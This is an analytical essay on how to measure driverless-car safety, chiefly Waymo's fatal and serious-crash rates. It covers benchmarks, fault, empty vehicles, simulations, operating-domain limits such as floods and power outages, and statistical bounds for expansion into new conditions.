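At the human rate of 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 6 fatal crashes. Two fatal crashes would be 67% fewer than expected, and three would be 50% fewer. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6% chance of two or fewer and a 15% chance of three or fewer, so neither result is statistically significant at the 95% level. If the count is two, the 95% confidence interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more.

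A small change in the benchmark would change the result. If Waymo had two fatal crashes, it would pass at a benchmark of about 2.3 but not at 2.2. In San Francisco County, police records from 2022 imply about 3.9 involvements per 100 million miles for passenger vehicles on surface streets. Applying that rate to Waymo's Bay Area miles would raise the expected number of fatal crashes from 6.0 to 7.4 and lower the chance of human drivers having two or fewer to 2%. However, some of those miles were in quieter suburbs. If the slow streets that Waymo uses halved the benchmark everywhere, that chance would be more than 40%.

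Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles in its cities to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it does not report them as a separate category. It has published human benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to make the comparison once it calculates that it has enough miles. This is reasonable given these numbers, but publishing the count now, with a wide confidence interval, would let outsiders follow the evidence as it accumulates.

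### Involvement is not fault

In both driverless fatal crashes, someone else ran into the back of the Waymo. The ADS seems, on the available accounts, to have done little to cause either death, but both count as involvements.

Waymo includes every collision regardless of blame and points out that fault is a legal question. This is fair as long as the human benchmark follows the same rule. That benchmark also includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light. Removing these cases from Waymo's record but not from the human one would make Waymo look much safer than it is.

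Comparing only the crashes that each group caused would require someone to assign blame. Teoh and colleagues did this for Waymo by reading the company's own accounts, and judged its car to be the main contributor, or possibly so, in 10 of its 64 driverless crashes. They had no similar judgement for the 900,509 crash involvements of human drivers. SegmentFault's summary describes a separate review of 38 Waymo crashes between July 2024 and February 2025 that allegedly caused an injury or set off an airbag. That review found one crash clearly Waymo's fault and 34 mostly or entirely the fault of others.

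Leaving out blameless crashes would also hide how well drivers avoid collisions that other people are about to cause. A careful driver sometimes avoids one by noticing a speeding car early or by not braking suddenly. A fleet that never caused a crash would have a perfect record even if it was involved in many that a careful driver would have avoided.

When a death rate counts every fatal crash a vehicle is involved in, regardless of fault, even a perfect driver's rate will be above zero, because other drivers will sometimes hit that vehicle. As a fleet causes fewer crashes, a larger share of its remaining fatal crashes depends on other road users. Where and when the fleet drives then matters more to its death rate, because this affects how many drunk or speeding drivers it meets.

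### Serious injuries as a substitute

Deaths are rare, so Waymo combines them with serious injuries. Its human benchmark for the combined measure is 0.21 per million miles, roughly ten times the rate of fatal involvements in the IIHS data. A fleet with no such crash could show it was below this benchmark after only 14 million miles. Waymo says it includes deaths because a system with few serious injuries but many deaths would otherwise look safe.

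The combined measure is a sound count of severe crashes, but most of those crashes are non-fatal. Of the 57 serious crashes that human drivers would have had over Waymo's 271 million miles, only about 6 would have been fatal. A fleet that had all 6 fatal crashes and none of the other 51 would still show an 89% reduction. The press often repeats the figure without making this distinction. Quartz (2026), for example, reported that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes causing "serious or fatal injury", which readers could easily mistake for a finding about deaths.

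An analyst can estimate a fleet's deaths from its count of serious injuries by assuming that its severe crashes are fatal as often as human drivers' are. The share that are fatal should rise with speed. A car's kinetic energy increases with the square of its speed, so a car has more than three times as much energy at 45 mph as at 25 mph, and more of the people it severely injures will die.

Suppose human drivers have 20 severe crashes over some distance, 10 on slow streets, where 5% are fatal, and 10 on fast roads, where 20% are fatal. They would average 2.5 fatal crashes. If an ADS prevented every severe crash on the slow streets but none on the fast roads, it would have 50% fewer severe crashes but only 20% fewer fatal ones. Because severe crashes are more often fatal on fast roads, a ratio of deaths to serious injuries from city streets would also underestimate deaths on rural highways.

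Waymo's record hints that the human ratio of fatal to severe crashes does not fit its fleet, even on city streets. In San Francisco County in 2022, 13% of the passenger vehicles in severe crashes on surface streets were in fatal ones. For Waymo, the share seems to be at least two out of three. If the true share were 13%, at least two of three severe crashes would be fatal about 4% of the time.

Three crashes are too few to settle the matter, and small samples often show patterns by chance. But one plausible explanation is that an ADS that keeps to the speed limit and rarely hits anything prevents most ordinary severe crashes, leaving mainly those in which someone else was driving very dangerously. These would be few but unusually deadly, so the reduction in deaths could be large but still much smaller than the 95% that Waymo reports for serious injury or worse.

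### Empty vehicles

A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who can die in a crash, while a robotaxi on its way to a passenger or a charging depot has none. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes (48%) had nobody aboard. Of these 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes involving occupied Waymo cars.

Jang measured the effect across companies in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*.

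| | Share of crashes in which anyone was injured |
|---|---|
| Human-driven vehicles | 66% |
| Driverless, occupied | 44% |
| Driverless, empty | 14% |
| Driverless, all | 28% |

Jang finds a gap in severity between human-driven and driverless vehicles of 37.5 percentage points when counting all driverless cars and 21.8 points when counting only occupied ones. Jang therefore attributes about 42% of the apparent gap to occupancy. This figure covers injuries of any kind and may not hold for deaths. Occupied and empty cars may also differ in other ways, because a car carrying a passenger may take different routes, at different hours and speeds, from one that is repositioning.

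Waymo replies that an empty car can still injure people outside it, and that its airbag results do not depend on who is inside. Airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too, and the reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle is 82%, the same as the reduction in injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of Waymo's advantage in injuries. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because most crashes that set off an airbag kill nobody.

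Driving with nobody aboard can lower a fleet's rate of fatal crashes even if it drives no more safely than people do. Suppose that in half of human drivers' fatal crashes, only people in the driver's own car die. A fleet that drove just as people do, but was empty for 48% of its miles, would have about 24% fewer fatal crashes. The actual share of empty miles is unknown because Waymo does not publish its mileage by occupancy.

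Whether to remove this effect depends on the purpose of the comparison. An empty car that hits a tree kills nobody, which Teoh and colleagues acknowledge is a benefit to the public, though they add that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse it. But the benefit does not come from better driving, and a passenger gains nothing from miles the car drives without them. Having nobody aboard also does not protect people outside the car. In Tempe, and by Humanoid Liability's account in San Francisco, the Waymo was empty and someone outside it died.

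### Reconstructing past fatal crashes

Researchers can also study deaths in simulation, without waiting for a fleet to accumulate miles. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo collected records of the fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo runs its service. They kept those in which a passenger vehicle was one of the first two parties to collide and for which they had a usable map. They used police files to reconstruct how each vehicle had moved before the impact, then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software in simulation.

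The simulations replaced 91 drivers across the 72 crashes with Waymo's software. Of these drivers, 52 had started the conflict with an unexpected manoeuvre, such as running a red light, and 39 had to respond to somebody else's. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the responding driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining three cases (8%), another vehicle struck the simulated Waymo from behind, and the outcome was much the same as in the real crash.

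Both known fatal driverless crashes also began with an impact from behind. The simulations therefore identified a type of fatal crash that the software could not avoid, four years before the fleet was in one. This is some reason to trust the method, though two crashes are a small sample and such impacts are hard for any driver to avoid.

The result for drivers who started the conflict is less impressive than it sounds, because the study replaced people with the software at the moment of a fatal mistake, when some of them were presumably drunk, speeding or distracted. An average driver in the same place would usually have avoided that mistake too, so the simulation does not measure how much safer the software is than an average driver. Scanlon and colleagues suggest comparing the software with an attentive human in future work, and the result for responding drivers is already closer to that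 comparison.

Each simulation also produced a single outcome. The researchers did not model the uncertainty in reconstructions that rely on police reports, or variation in how the software would perform. They warn that judging the system on so few crashes would risk tuning it to those cases.

A collection of human crashes also leaves out the new kinds of crash that an ADS might cause. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Replaying human crashes would probably not have revealed that failure. Only real driving, or tests designed to find such failures, can show how often they happen.

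The method has a problem that Scanlon and colleagues call the "ODD dilemma". A national sample of fatal crashes includes many that could not happen in the fleet's domain, but a local sample that fits the domain is small. The mix of fatal crashes varies even within one metropolitan area. Collisions between crossing or turning vehicles make up a larger share in Chandler than in the rest of the Phoenix area. Single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of fatal crashes in the Phoenix area than in the rest of the country, and crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or animals make up a larger share. A developer that expands into a new city therefore has to reconstruct that city's fatal crashes as well.

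## Trips and risks left outside the permitted conditions

A fleet's crash rate covers only the miles its cars drive. If a company stops service in a storm, some of its passengers will travel in cars with human drivers instead, and any crash they have counts as a human-driver crash. If a robotaxi stops in the road because it can't continue, it may delay an ambulance without hitting anything. A low fatality rate for the fleet therefore doesn't show how many people die on the roads as a whole.

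### Which crashes count at the boundary

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the agency's current crash-reporting rule, requires a company to report a crash above certain thresholds of harm or damage if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. A failed attempt to turn the system on during that period also counts as engagement.

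| At the edge of the domain | Must the company report a later crash? | Does the crash enter the driverless rate? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator or ADS refuses the trip | No | No |
| The ADS hands over to a human | Only if the ADS was engaged in the last 30 seconds | Usually not |
| The ADS stops in a minimal risk condition | Yes, while the ADS is engaged and for 30 seconds afterwards | Yes, if something hits the car |
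| The ADS drives on without noticing the change | Yes | Yes |

A 30-second reporting window is long enough to include most crashes that happen right after a handover, since a car at 60 mph covers half a mile in that time. But if a person takes over in fog and crashes two minutes later, the company doesn't have to report the crash, even though the ADS drove them into the fog.

The rule also determines only what companies report, and analysts then choose what to count. Teoh and colleagues removed incidents in which a human was driving before calculating Waymo's rate. That makes sense for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, but for a Level 3 feature in a private car it would remove the crashes that follow a bad handover to the driver.

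A stopped robotaxi can contribute to a crash without touching anyone, for example if a driver swerves around it and hits a cyclist. NHTSA treats the robotaxi as involved if its braking, steering or other operation contributed, or allegedly contributed, to the crash. Waymo's published comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so such a crash could appear in NHTSA's data but not in Waymo's rate.

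If the ADS fails to notice that conditions have changed, any reportable crash counts in full. The report form has a field for whether the vehicle was within its ODD at the time. Outsiders could use the answers to see how often cars crash after leaving their ODD, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep them confidential. NHTSA also publishes its crash counts without adjusting them for ODD, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

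### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in nearly a third of San Francisco put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and some cars sat at intersections and added to the congestion.

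The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, asked Waymo about the stoppages. Waymo (2026) replied that some traffic signals were out by noon, but that the requests did not far exceed their usual level until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders moved. It cautioned that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

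Waymo's crash rate doesn't count stops, so all 1,593 stops could have happened without changing it. The main danger is that stopped cars delay emergency services. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads during an earthquake, flood or fire.

Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but a fleet shares software and remote staff, so many cars can fail at once. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped Waymo robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. In April 2026, at least a hundred robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu also stopped in traffic in one city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities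 after flooding* (2026).

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. It told the commission that the outage raised no safety issue for the new rules to address. It also opposed having to publicly disclose later changes to its ODD through the commission, noting that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already describes each company's ODD on its website. A dated record of changes would be more useful than those descriptions to analysts who follow a fleet's crash rate over time.

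The California DMV's new rules also let local officials declare a temporary emergency zone that automated vehicles must leave and may not enter, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This should keep more cars away from a fire, but a car already in the zone may be unable to leave while it waits for a remote worker.

### Floods and construction zones

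On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio. Nobody was hurt.

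Waymo restricted its operations the same day and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher, while it developed a permanent remedy. The restriction was a response to a known defect, regardless of its effect on the fleet's crash rate.

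The interim remedy did not keep every car out of floodwater. In Atlanta a month later, one Waymo stalled with water almost up to its headlights, and another repeatedly drove a newspaper reporter through flooded streets before leaving her stranded. The remedy was for higher-speed roads, so it may not have applied to these streets. Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. On 18 November it suspended its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

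The San Antonio incident would not affect Waymo's published crash rate, because the city is not among the five in its results. It also may not count as a crash, because NHTSA defines a crash as an impact with another road user or property that causes damage or injury. Read literally, that definition covers a car that floats into a creek only if the car hits something.

Another recall covered Waymo cars that could enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the ADS might not recognise the zone, or might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Semafor reported that Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May to work on how its cars handle construction zones. The pause is hard to explain as an attempt to lower the measured fatality rate, since human drivers have fewer deaths per mile on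 freeways than on surface streets.

### Total deaths

To find out whether a restricted fleet reduces deaths overall, an analyst has to include the miles it leaves to people:

total deaths = Σ (machine milesᵢ × machine rateᵢ + human milesᵢ × human rateᵢ)

The sum covers every driving condition i. It uses the same rates as the weighted average for a single fleet, but a trip outside the ADS's permitted conditions stays in the total if a human drives it. The analyst must also assign each death to only one vehicle, or a fatal crash between a robotaxi and a human-driven car will count twice.

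In the earlier example, human drivers have 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in easy conditions and 2.0 in hard ones. Suppose they drive 6 billion easy miles and 4 billion hard miles a year, and an ADS then takes over all the easy miles and has half the human death rate on them.

| | Deaths on 6 billion easy miles | Deaths on 4 billion hard miles | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans drive every mile | 30 | 80 | 110 |
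| ADS drives the easy miles | 15 | 80 | 95 |

The ADS's rate of 0.25 is 77% below the old human average of 1.10, but total deaths fall by only about 14%. The easy miles accounted for 30 of the 110 deaths. An ADS that stayed out of hard conditions could prevent at most those 30, or 27% of the total, even if it never had a fatal crash. The ADS in the earlier example, with a rate of 0.6 on easy miles, would raise total deaths from 110 to 116.

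Once the ADS has taken over the easy miles, people drive only the hard ones, so the human death rate rises from 1.10 to 2.0 even though nobody drives any worse. Compared with this new human average, the ADS would appear 88% safer instead of 77%. The effect is negligible today because Waymo's entire record of 271 million driverless miles is less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. If robotaxis took over a large share of easy miles, the national average would become a steadily worse benchmark.

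The example assumes that the ADS replaces average human driving in each condition. Robotaxis would prevent more than 15 deaths if they mostly carried people who would otherwise have driven home drunk, and fewer if they mostly replaced careful professional drivers.

### What riders do when service stops

Refusing a trip in a storm prevents deaths only if what the passenger does instead is safer. Suppose people travel a share s of the refused miles in human-driven cars, and the rest of the travel either doesn't happen or shifts to buses and trains, with few enough deaths to ignore. The refusal then lowers total deaths if

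ADS rate in the storm > s × human rate in the storm

If the human fatality rate in the storm is 2.0 and every refused passenger takes a human-driven car instead, refusing trips saves lives only if the ADS's rate would have been above 2.0. If half of the refused miles go by car, refusing saves lives if the ADS's rate would have been above 1.0. An operator that has never driven in such a storm can't know its rate there, which is a good reason to be cautious. But it also can't claim that staying off the road saved lives without some idea of s, the share of refused miles that go by car anyway.

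There seems to be no published study of what riders do when a robotaxi company suspends service. The closest evidence is a California study of ordinary ride-hailing that used an app and a survey to follow the trips of 9,600 people. Its main finding, quoted by the San Francisco news site 48 Hills (2024), was that more than half of ride-hail trips replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new vehicle miles, and 5.8% were trips that people would not otherwise have made. According to Streetsblog California (2024), about 30% of ride-hail trips replaced public transport, and people without cars were among those least likely to cancel a trip if ride-hailing were unavailable.

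From these figures alone, s would be roughly a half. It is probably higher during a robotaxi suspension, because riders can still call a human-driven Uber or Lyft and few people want to walk or wait for a bus in heavy rain. But some storms and outages are bad enough to keep people at home. During the San Francisco power failure, the city's emergency department advised residents to stay home.

Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a summary of data from California's regulator, shows that Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of 3.9 million trip requests in the last quarter of 2025. That leaves about 175,000 unfulfilled requests, but the total does not show how many of them Waymo turned down because of conditions. The fulfilled share was slightly higher than in the previous quarter, even though the power failure happened in this one. A one-evening suspension is too short to stand out in three months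 of data, and people who see that the service is closed may never make a request.

### Whether robotaxis add traffic

Robotaxis can also add miles that nobody drove before, either by attracting new trips or by driving empty between passengers. Let r be the human death rate on the miles that the fleet replaces, and a the fleet's own rate. The fleet lowers total deaths only if

fleet miles ÷ replaced miles < r ÷ a

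In the example, r ÷ a is 2, so the benefit disappears if the fleet drives twice as many miles as it replaces. If an ADS is only 20% safer than human drivers, the benefit disappears at 1.25 times as many miles.

Empty driving alone can bring a fleet close to such limits. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim used Waymo's reports to the California commission to separate miles driven with a passenger from miles driven empty. From August 2023 to December 2025, the cars drove 86 million miles in the state, about 54% of them with a passenger. The empty distance per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8, but the share of miles with a passenger has levelled off at 55% to 57% since mid-2025.

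Waymo's safety releases don't separate empty miles, so these reports also help show whether empty cars crash less. About 46% of the California miles were empty, and the car was empty in 48% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study. The dates and cities differ, but an empty Waymo seems to crash about as often per mile as an occupied one.

A fleet that carries passengers on 54% of its miles drives about 1.87 miles for each mile with a passenger. If the ADS in the example replaced private cars on all 6 billion easy miles, it would have to drive about 11.2 billion miles and would cause 28 deaths instead of 15. Total deaths would be 108, only 2 fewer than with human drivers alone. This estimate is pessimistic because an empty car has no occupants to kill. Robotaxis also replace some human ride-hailing trips, and Abdelhalim cites an estimate that ride-hailing drivers have no passenger for more than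 40% of their miles. Replacing those trips would add at most about 12% to the miles driven.

There is less evidence on new trips. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that, according to an Uber document, robotaxis increased overall ride-hailing in San Francisco, and Austin and Atlanta became two of Uber's fastest-growing US areas. Uber has an interest in this claim because it is planning its own robotaxi service in San Francisco. Even if the claim is correct, traffic may not have increased, because some of the new passengers may have left their own cars at home.

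Early customers may also not be typical of later ones. YipitData, which analyses consumer purchases, followed 268 established Uber riders who began using Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025. In the first half of that year, they had averaged 18.6 Uber trips each, 72% more than riders who never used Waymo. No study seems to have measured whether robotaxis have increased total traffic in any city.

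Added miles are unlikely to cancel Waymo's measured advantage in injury crashes. If its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, they would have to drive more than five times the human-driven miles they replace before the number of injury crashes rose. Nobody can yet calculate the same limit for deaths because Waymo's fatal-crash rate is still too uncertain.

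## What a record in easy conditions says about harder ones

Most evidence on driverless cars comes from city streets in places with little snow. When a company lets its cars onto freeways or into a snowy city, its existing record covers only part of the driving to come. The fleet's weighted average then includes a rate for the new condition, which nobody has measured. If an ADS has never driven in snow, its lack of crashes in snow is not evidence that it drives well there.

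### How a fleet average can hide a dangerous condition

Take a fleet that has 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in easy conditions, the same as human drivers in the earlier example. Its developer moves 10% of its miles to a new, harder condition, where the fleet's rate is x. The new average is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × x = 0.45 + 0.1x

This is at or below the human average of 1.10 if x is 6.5 or less. Human drivers have a rate of 2.0 on hard miles, so the fleet could be more than three times as deadly as people in the new condition and still have an overall rate no higher than theirs.

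A matched benchmark would reveal the problem, because people who drove the same mix would have a rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.65, and the fleet's 1.10 is 69% above that. But the deaths would take time to accumulate. At 6.5 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would average one death in the new condition for every 15 million miles driven in it, or every 154 million miles driven overall. Waymo put its total at more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026, so a fleet of that size would take about nine months to drive 154 million miles.

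A cumulative average can obscure an even higher fatality rate in the new condition. Suppose the fleet had driven 270 million easy miles before driving 10 million in the new condition. Its all-time average would stay below 1.10 even if its rate there was 17, more than eight times the human rate.

### A bound that gives no credit for other conditions

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem, because a reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down in several kinds of incident, and the mix in use may differ from the mix in testing. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows what a tester can still claim in that case.

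Suppose the system passes nᵢ tests of incident type i without a failure, and in use a share pᵢ of its incidents will be of that type. With confidence 1 − α, its overall probability of failure per incident is at most about

max(pᵢ ÷ nᵢ) × ln(1 ÷ α)

where "max" picks the type with the most use relative to testing. For 95% confidence, ln(1 ÷ α) is about 3.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. If qᵢ is the chance of failure in an incident of type i, a perfect test record has less than about a 5% chance of occurring when the sum of all the qᵢnᵢ is 3 or more. Bishop and Povyakalo look for the values of qᵢ that keep the sum within this limit and make the system fail as often as possible in use. In the worst case, all the failures are in the type that was tested least relative to how often it occurs in use. If testing and use have the same mix of incident types, the bound is 3 ÷ N for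 N tests in total, which is the rule used earlier for a fleet with no fatal crash.

In one numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only 6 of which are of one rare type. The upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 per 1,000 incidents. If the rare type then makes up 10.2% of incidents instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to about 40 per 1,000. Another 300 tests of that type, only 10% more testing overall, would lower it to 2.2 per 1,000.

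Bishop and Povyakalo also derive a version for continuous operation, in which running time replaces the number of tests, and miles can replace time. The table applies this version to a fleet that has driven 272 million miles in easy conditions and then starts driving in a new one, with no fatal crash in either.

| Miles so far in the new condition | Overall bound if 10% of future miles are in it | Overall bound if 1% are | Bound for the new condition alone |
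|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30 | 3.0 | 300 |
| 5 million | 6.0 | 1.1 | 60 |
| 10 million | 3.0 | 1.1 | 30 |
| 27 million | 1.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

The bounds are in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If the vehicle has driven no miles in the new condition, the formula divides by zero, so there is no upper bound.

Keeping the new condition to a small share of miles keeps the overall bound low, which favors expanding slowly. But it does little to reassure passengers who travel in that condition. A fleet that drives 1% of its miles in the new condition, and has driven 5 million miles there without a fatal crash, still has an overall bound of 1.1, but its rate in that condition could be as high as 60. It would need about 150 million miles there without a fatal crash to show that the rate is below 2.0.

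The method requires independent tests, no failures and testers who would recognise a failure. The types of incident must not overlap, and someone must know in what proportions they will occur in future. Driverless fleets do not meet these conditions well. Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, and the company keeps changing its software. The types can also overlap, since a single mile can be dark, wet and on a freeway. An analyst could treat each combination as a separate type, but most combinations would contain few miles.

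The bound is also deliberately pessimistic because it treats success in one condition as no evidence about any other, even though a car that reliably brakes for pedestrians in one city will probably brake for them in the next. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) is less strict. It treats a large change, such as moving to another country, as a change in the failure rate and estimates the old and new rates jointly. How much the old record counts depends on how closely the assessor believes the two rates are linked.

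### Borrowing from other cities

Insurers need an estimate as well as an upper limit, because they have to price cover for a fleet before it has driven in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from a standard actuarial formula:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate for all cities

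The weight Z, called credibility, lies between 0 and 1. It is higher when a city has more data and when cities differ more from one another.

Jang applied the formula to 648 crashes of all severities that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026. The mileage is an estimate based on totals that Waymo has published.

| | Miles (millions) | Own crash rate per million miles | Weight Z | Estimate |
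|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Even in Phoenix, with nearly 47 million miles, the city's own record gets less than half the weight. The table also shows that one city's crash rate can be a poor predictor of another's. At the rate in Phoenix, where Waymo opened its first commercial service, its cars would have had about 105 crashes over their San Francisco miles, but they had 254.

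Injury rates have transferred better, since they vary little between cities in Waymo's own results. Atlanta, which Waymo added in June 2026, is a useful check because the earlier results did not include it. Over 5.4 million miles there, Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 94% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, both statistically significant. It also reports no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. These results are good evidence that the system can move from one city's surface streets to another's, but much weaker evidence about how it would perform on freeways or in snow.

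To forecast crashes in a city with no record, Jang relies more on data from cities that resemble it. A neural network compares places by their road layout, land use, population and past crashes, and gives each pair of cities a similarity score. The resulting forecasts are very uncertain. Boston, which most resembles San Francisco, has a median forecast of 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.3. Miami's interval runs from 0.05 to 11.3.

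The medians are also far below the 5.59 crashes per million miles that Waymo's cars had across the four cities, probably because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, that effect raises the rate about sixfold for the version involved in nearly all the crashes. An insurer who used the medians without adjusting them would probably charge far too little.

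Jang tested the method by predicting each city's crashes from the other three. Allowing for differences between cities worked much better than applying one average everywhere, but the similarity scores did no better than treating the cities as interchangeable. Four cities may be too few to show whether the scores help. In simulations where the scores were correct by design, it took about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of seeing an advantage over a simpler measure of similarity.

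Denver's forecast has the narrowest interval of the three new cities because its streets resemble those of Austin and Phoenix, but the forecast doesn't account for snow. The scores exclude weather, and the model's separate weather terms cover only rain and fog. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo was carrying passengers on Denver's streets by November 2026. Waymo's September results cover five other cities, none with appreciable snow, so they contain almost no evidence about driving in a Denver winter.

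### What is easy for people may be hard for machines

Ranking conditions by human crash rates assumes that the same conditions are difficult for an automated driving system (ADS), but an ADS may misread a row of traffic cones that almost any person would understand. Jang acknowledges that similarity scores based on human crashes could miss problems specific to automated driving, such as trouble with construction zones or emergency vehicles.

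Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) analyzed crash records in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* and reported that the odds of an ADS crash were 5.25 times the human odds at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times when turning.

Nearly half of the automated-vehicle crashes in their full dataset involved cars with only Level 2 driver assistance, but the two odds ratios come from a smaller set of 548 ADS crashes in California. The researchers matched each ADS crash to five crashes of human-driven vehicles with the same type of road and the same or a similar location, day of the week and time of day. They used a statistical model to find which features were more common in the ADS crashes than in the matched human ones.

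Because the study compares crashes only with other crashes, a ratio of 5.25 could mean that ADS vehicles crash unusually often at dusk or unusually rarely at other times. The study's design therefore does not support the paper's claim that ADS crashes "occur more frequently" in these conditions.

The result for rain has a similar weakness. The odds of an ADS crash in rain were about a third of the human odds, and Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that radar helps automated vehicles detect objects in bad weather. But the odds would also be low if companies had kept their cars off the road in heavy rain.

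The dawn and dusk result depends on very few crashes. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplementary tables, 2.6% of the 548 ADS crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of all human crashes. The ADS odds were therefore about half the human odds before matching, but about five times as high after it. Matching can legitimately reverse a result, but with so few crashes and a 95% interval from 2.6 to 10.8, this one needs confirmation from a larger sample. The unmatched shares of crashes that involved turning were almost equal, at 10.8% for ADS vehicles and 10.5% for human drivers.

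It is also unclear how much of the result concerns automated driving. In the wider data, a person was driving in 72% of the rear-end crashes in which an ADS-equipped car hit the vehicle ahead. If the matched set includes such crashes, the result partly reflects how test drivers performed. Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid criticised the paper for not describing the systems at each level of automation in detail (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles*, 2024).

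The turning result seems to conflict with *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, in which Jang found that turns across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. Jang does not consider the two results directly comparable, partly because the later study included only driverless cars and separated different kinds of turn.

### Waymo on freeways

Human drivers have far fewer deaths per mile on freeways than on surface streets, so freeways are a practical test of whether roads that are easy for people are also easy for autonomous vehicles. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human backup, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

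In January 2024, Waymo announced driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for its own employees (Waymo, 2024). It opened freeway trips to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, beginning with early-access riders (Jacobs, *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix*). The cars used the same software and sensors as in the city, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025).

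Before the launch, Waymo staged dangerous situations on a closed course, such as an overturned car or a motorcyclist riding between lanes. It then reran them in simulation with different details, Government Technology reported. Waymo also said it had driven "millions of miles" on freeways with employees and guests. That many miles is enough to find common problems but not to measure a death rate. At the human rate on urban interstates, about 0.63 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths in 10 million miles is 0.06.

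None of the problems that emerged involved deaths. In May 2026 a Bay Area rider wrote that his Waymo had sped past trucks in a closed construction area with police chasing it, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). Waymo paused its freeway service that week to update its software. It returned to Phoenix's freeways on 29 July and planned to resume in other cities soon after, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

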